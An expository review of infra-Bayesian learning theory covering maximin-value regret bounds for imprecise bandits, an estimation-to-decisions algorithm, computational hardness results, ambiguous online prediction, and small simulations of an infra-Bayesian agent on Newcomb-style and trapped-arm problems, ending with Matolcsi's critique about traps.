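If a class of hypotheses is learnable, a patient enough learner ends up with almost no regret under any of them, but learnability doesn't determine how patient the learner has to be. Since 2024 Kosoy and her co-authors have worked out how fast regret grows with the number of rounds, and in 2026 another group tested an infra-Bayesian agent in small simulations.

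### Imprecise bandits

Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, began with problems in which a learner repeatedly chooses an arm and sees an outcome. In one example, a city sets the durations of its traffic lights every day. People in one neighbourhood make a fixed average number of leisure trips, but nobody can predict how those trips will divide between the beach and the cinema, and people may even react to the lights. A hypothesis therefore specifies the average total and leaves the split open. The city wants settings that keep waiting times low even under the worst split for those settings.

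Write M(a) for the set of outcome distributions that hypothesis M allows after arm a. In every round nature picks any distribution from this set, and its choice can depend on everything that has happened so far. The *maximin value* of M is the highest expected reward that an arm guarantees,

V(M) = max over a of ( min over P in M(a) of E_P[reward] ).

Over T rounds, the learner's *maximin-value regret* is

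T × V(M) − (the learner's expected total reward),

with nature doing its worst within M. This is an easier target than hindsight regret, because the best fixed arm in hindsight can expect at least V(M) a round. Kosoy settled for it because the usual methods for adversarial bandits don't work here. The city has infinitely many possible settings, and drivers might abruptly change their habits when a red light gets slightly longer, so the results of one setting may reveal little about its neighbours.

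Her algorithm is optimistic about which hypothesis is true and pessimistic within each one. It keeps the hypotheses that fit the data so far, picks the one with the highest maximin value and plays that hypothesis's best arm. The learner has no regret if the arm earns at least that value, and otherwise gets evidence against the hypothesis and can narrow the list. Apart from logarithmic factors, the regret grows no faster than √T, and the bound doesn't depend on the number of arms. The proof requires each hypothesis to consist of linear equations about the average outcome, such as a fixed total number of trips. Kosoy found that simple hypotheses in the form of inequalities often lead to poor bounds.

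### Two models of the same bandit

In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) extended this to a much wider range of problems. Each hypothesis, which they call a model, again maps an act to a convex set of distributions from which nature can pick freely. A household robot, for example, might predict quite well how objects will move but only roughly what people will do, and people may react to how the robot behaved yesterday.

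Maximin-value regret sounds like a recipe for settling for the worst case. It isn't, as long as the learner has low regret on several models at once. Suppose there are two arms, each of which pays 1 or nothing, and two models of how often they pay:

| Model | Chance that A pays | Chance that B pays | Maximin value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | at least 0.4 | anything | 0.4 |
| Strong | at least 0.4 | at least 0.7 | 0.7 |

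A learner who only had the weak model could play A forever. But suppose nature isn't hostile, and B pays 80 per cent of the time. Both models are then true, and low regret on the strong one means earning nearly 0.7 a round, so the learner has to try B often enough to find out that it pays well. With so few arms, Exp3 can achieve low regret on both models. Its regret bound for two arms over 10,000 rounds is about 167, so the learner averages at least 0.683 a round if the strong model is true and 0.383 if only the weak one is.

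In general, the learner's average reward comes close to or exceeds the highest maximin value of any true model. This guarantee requires no prior over the models, but at least one of them must be true. Here it guarantees only about 0.7, although B yields 0.8, unless the learner has a third true model with a higher maximin value.

### Forecasts from a prediction market

Exp3 doesn't scale to problems with very many acts, so Appel and Kosoy adapted an algorithm called *Estimations to Decisions*. Each round has three steps:

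1. An estimator forecasts the outcome of every act.
2. The learner chooses the odds of playing each act.
3. The learner sees the outcome, updates the estimator and drops any model that has disagreed with the forecasts more than a true model plausibly would.

The second step has to balance earning against learning. One way to express the balance is to choose the odds that minimise

max over M of [ V(M) − (expected reward under the forecast) − γ × (average squared distance from the forecast to M) ],

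where γ is the value of information. (The algorithm uses a close relative of this formula.) If a model promises much more than the forecast, the learner should play acts on which the two disagree, because the outcomes will then count against one of them. The distance is zero whenever the forecast lies inside the model's set, since nature could have picked that distribution without breaking the model's rules.

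The estimator works like a prediction market, as Kosoy's 2017 forecaster did, with a bettor for each model. It sets the forecasts to hold the bettors' total wealth constant, so no bettor can keep winning and the forecasts have to approach every true model. With 1,000 models, the total squared distance from the forecasts to a true model stays below about 12.2 with 99 per cent probability, over any number of rounds.

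A forecast can agree perfectly with a true model and still be too high. Suppose the model guarantees that an arm pays at least 0.7, the arm pays 0.8, and the estimator keeps forecasting 0.9. Appel and Kosoy therefore added a pessimistic bettor, who profits whenever rewards keep falling short of the forecasts.

### Large numbers and slow algorithms

The method gives a bound for *episodic* learning, in which the learner goes through the same kind of task again and again. Suppose each of T episodes has H steps, and the task has S states and A possible actions. The regret is then at most

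Õ( H√(S³AT) ),

where Õ means that the formula leaves out constants and logarithms. In 2021 Yi Tian and co-authors had proved a bound of Õ(H²(SAT²)^(1/3)) for a similar setting. The new bound grows like √T instead of T^(2/3), so it is better when T is large. (One of the two factors of H in the older bound comes from a different scale for rewards.) Tian and co-authors had also shown that hindsight regret can grow exponentially with the length of an episode, which is a strong reason to use the maximin value here.

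If rewards are on a common scale and constants and logarithms are ignored, the new bound is better than the old one only when T exceeds S⁷A. With 10 states and 4 actions, that is 40 million episodes. When each episode has 10 steps and the maximin value is at most 1, the new bound gives no useful guarantee until the learner has completed about 400,000 episodes. Those counts are far from practical for a robot in a kitchen, though real learners may do much better than a worst-case bound.

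The more serious gap is that Appel and Kosoy's algorithm isn't computationally efficient, because step 2 searches over all the acts and models. They left open whether any polynomial-time algorithm for episodic learning achieves regret proportional to √T.

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm with a √T regret bound for a special case of Kosoy's 2024 bandits, in which the arms and the outcomes each fill a ball and every hypothesis is a set of linear equations. Kosoy and Pathak first proved a bound that grew like T^(2/3), and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working from their notes, improved it to √T.

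Small changes make the problem *NP-hard*, which means that a fast algorithm for it would also solve a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. One such change is to replace the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the set of all probability distributions over a finite list. Because the simplex is a very natural case, the range of tractable problems looks narrow so far. Kosoy and Pathak also constructed an example in which finding the best arm is easy once you know the true hypothesis, but learning is still hard.

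### Predicting no more and no less than one knows

All these bounds concern rewards. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2026) studies pure prediction instead, where the learner predicts a set of possible labels. For instance, a program that compresses Python files might predict which symbols can come next. After "2==", many symbols are legal, but "#" isn't.

A prediction is correct if it contains the actual label and no label that the true hypothesis rules out. Leaving out the actual label is an *overconfidence* mistake, and including an impossible one is an *underconfidence* mistake. Counting underconfidence as a mistake discourages the learner from always predicting that anything could happen. Underconfidence mistakes are harder to notice because the learner never sees the true hypothesis.

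In ordinary online learning with a true hypothesis in the class, the number of mistakes over N rounds either stays bounded or can grow in proportion to N. Kosoy proved that ambiguous learning adds exactly one case, so that, up to logarithmic factors, the best achievable number of mistakes is bounded, grows like √N or grows like N.

With k hypotheses, the learner can make at most k − 1 mistakes. Kosoy gives a simple infinite class for the middle case. The learner sees whole numbers, each with a label of 0 or 1. One secret number always has the label 1, and every other number can have either label. Over N rounds, the learner can predict "0 or 1" the first √N times it sees a number, and then predict "1" until that number appears with a 0. It makes at most √N underconfidence mistakes on the secret number. At most √N other numbers can appear often enough to cause an overconfidence mistake, and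 each causes only one. The total is at most 2√N, or 200 mistakes in 10,000 rounds. If the class allows every possible assignment of labels to numbers, seeing one number's label doesn't help the learner predict another's, and it can be wrong every time.

The same three cases occur in *apple tasting*, an older problem in which the learner finds out whether an apple is bad only by biting into it. Kosoy showed how to translate apple tasting into her setting without changing the best mistake bound. Her theory covers sets of labels but not yet sets of probability distributions, and it assumes that one of the hypotheses is true.

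### The first working agent

Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian learner, for bandits and similar one-step problems. They first tested it with a single distribution, where its results were identical to a Bayesian agent's. They then gave it a version of Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and up to $10 in the opaque one. It took only the opaque box when the predictor was right more than 55 per cent of the time and both boxes when the predictor was less accurate, which is the best policy in each case. The agent knew the predictor's accuracy and all the payoffs, so the Newcomb experiment tested its decision rule but not its learning.

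The next test had two arms. Arm 1 gives a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism, which may be adversarial, picks new probabilities within these ranges every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always plays arm 2 because its worst-case probability is higher, at 0.4 rather than 0.3. Its regret against the better arm is at most 0.3 per round, while a Bayesian agent that is certain arm 1 is better can have a regret of up to 0.5 per round.

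This is a weak test, because the losing Bayesians had put all their probability on one corner of the allowed region. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also play arm 2. Arm 2's range is arm 1's range moved up by 0.1, so arm 2 wins whether you compare the lowest values, the averages or the highest values. If arm 2's range had been 0.2 to 0.9, the Bayesian with a uniform prior would still have chosen arm 2, which would average 0.55 against arm 1's 0.5, while the maximin agent would have switched to arm 1.

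The infra-Bayesian agent also sticks to arm 2 no matter how high arm 1's rewards are. Aryal and colleagues defend this as correct, since an adversary could be making arm 1 look attractive. I don't find that convincing for a long run of rounds.

Over 10,000 rounds, Exp3 would average a reward of at least 0.383 here whatever the adversary did, and it would move to arm 1 if that arm kept giving higher rewards.

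### The trapped arm

In the last experiment, one arm pays 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world that is all there is to it. In a risky world, the arm that pays more often also has a small chance of costing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has ordinary probabilities for which arm is which, but none for whether the world is safe or risky. Regret here is the shortfall against the best policy for someone who knows everything about the world:

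| Worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian who expects 99% risky | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian who expects 1% risky | 0.650 | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 0.000 | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% risky | Bayesian who expects 1% risky | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than the Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior and tied with the one whose prior was right. Letting the misinformed Bayesian explore more, by acting on hypotheses drawn at random from its beliefs, reduced its median regret only to 595.2. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was about 100 times the Bayesian's.

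The agent never learned that a world was safe. The figures fit runs of 100 rounds and a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each time the agent plays the trapped arm. Playing that arm then lowers reward by 9.6 on average in a risky world, while avoiding it lowers reward by 0.4 in a safe one. So in the median run the agent played the more rewarding arm once and the other arm 99 times, in both safe and risky worlds. It learned which arm gave rewards more often and avoided that arm. The other arm behaves the same in both kinds of world, so playing it gave the agent no information about safety.

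A Bayesian acts the same way if it assigns a probability above 4 per cent to the world being risky. If that probability is w, the better-paying arm is worth 0.7 − 10w, which is below 0.3 when w is above 0.04. The misinformed Bayesian did badly because its prior was below this threshold, and a prior of 5 per cent would have avoided most of the damage.

It was also reasonable for the agent to avoid testing the arm. In a risky world with no time limit, playing it until the first catastrophe would lose about 960 in reward on average, while 100 rounds in a safe world can gain only 40 extra. Over a million rounds the gain would be 400,000, and a learner would have to test the arm to have low regret on "safe" and "risky" as separate models. The agent in the experiment instead had a single hypothesis that included both possibilities, with a maximin value of only 0.3 a round. Measured against that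 value, it had almost no regret in the safe worlds either.

### What low regret still permits

In 2023, when Matolcsi called the general guarantees weak, infra-Bayesians could show that some broad classes of hypotheses were learnable but had published no rates. The later theorems give rates, cover many more problems and let nature react to the learner. They answer the part of his criticism about how little had been proved.

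His other complaint, which still applies, was that a learner can meet its guarantee while making bad choices. In *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, he imagines an agent that has learned that a hot stove always burns its hand. It then finds a coin worth more to it than avoiding a burn. None of its hypotheses predicted this gain, so it can touch the stove and still meet its guarantee. The two-armed bandit has the same problem. If arm B yields 0.8 and arm A yields 0.4, a learner who wastes a quarter of the rounds on A still averages 0.7, which is all that the strong model requires.

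More models would help, such as one in which everything unrelated to the stove causes at most a certain average loss. Matolcsi objected that an average must be taken over some period. Any fixed period fails if the runs of good and bad luck keep getting longer, and a period that depends on the agent's lifespan can make the hypotheses impossible to learn.

Kosoy replied that a natural algorithm would touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis made that worthwhile. She then suggested a stricter requirement to rule out the behaviour, namely that the agent should converge to a policy that remains optimal when one adds a little noise to the true hypothesis. She withdrew the idea when she noticed that two hypotheses can both be true without sharing an optimal policy. She concluded that perhaps an agent with a rich enough prior can never be sure that the stove always burns, and has to keep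 checking now and then.

Checking is dangerous if the world contains traps, and none of the new bounds deals with those. In the episodic setting, each episode starts afresh, so no mistake lasts beyond it. In the bandit setting, nature can punish a wrong first move forever, but the regret doesn't include the loss. The sets don't depend on the past, so a model that lets nature give no reward after a mistake also lets it give none from the start, and its maximin value is zero. The trapped arm in the experiment wasn't a real trap either, since an agent that lost 1,000 went on to the next round. Matolcsi's example of a real trap was death, and he considered the problem wide open for both classical and infra-Bayesian learners.
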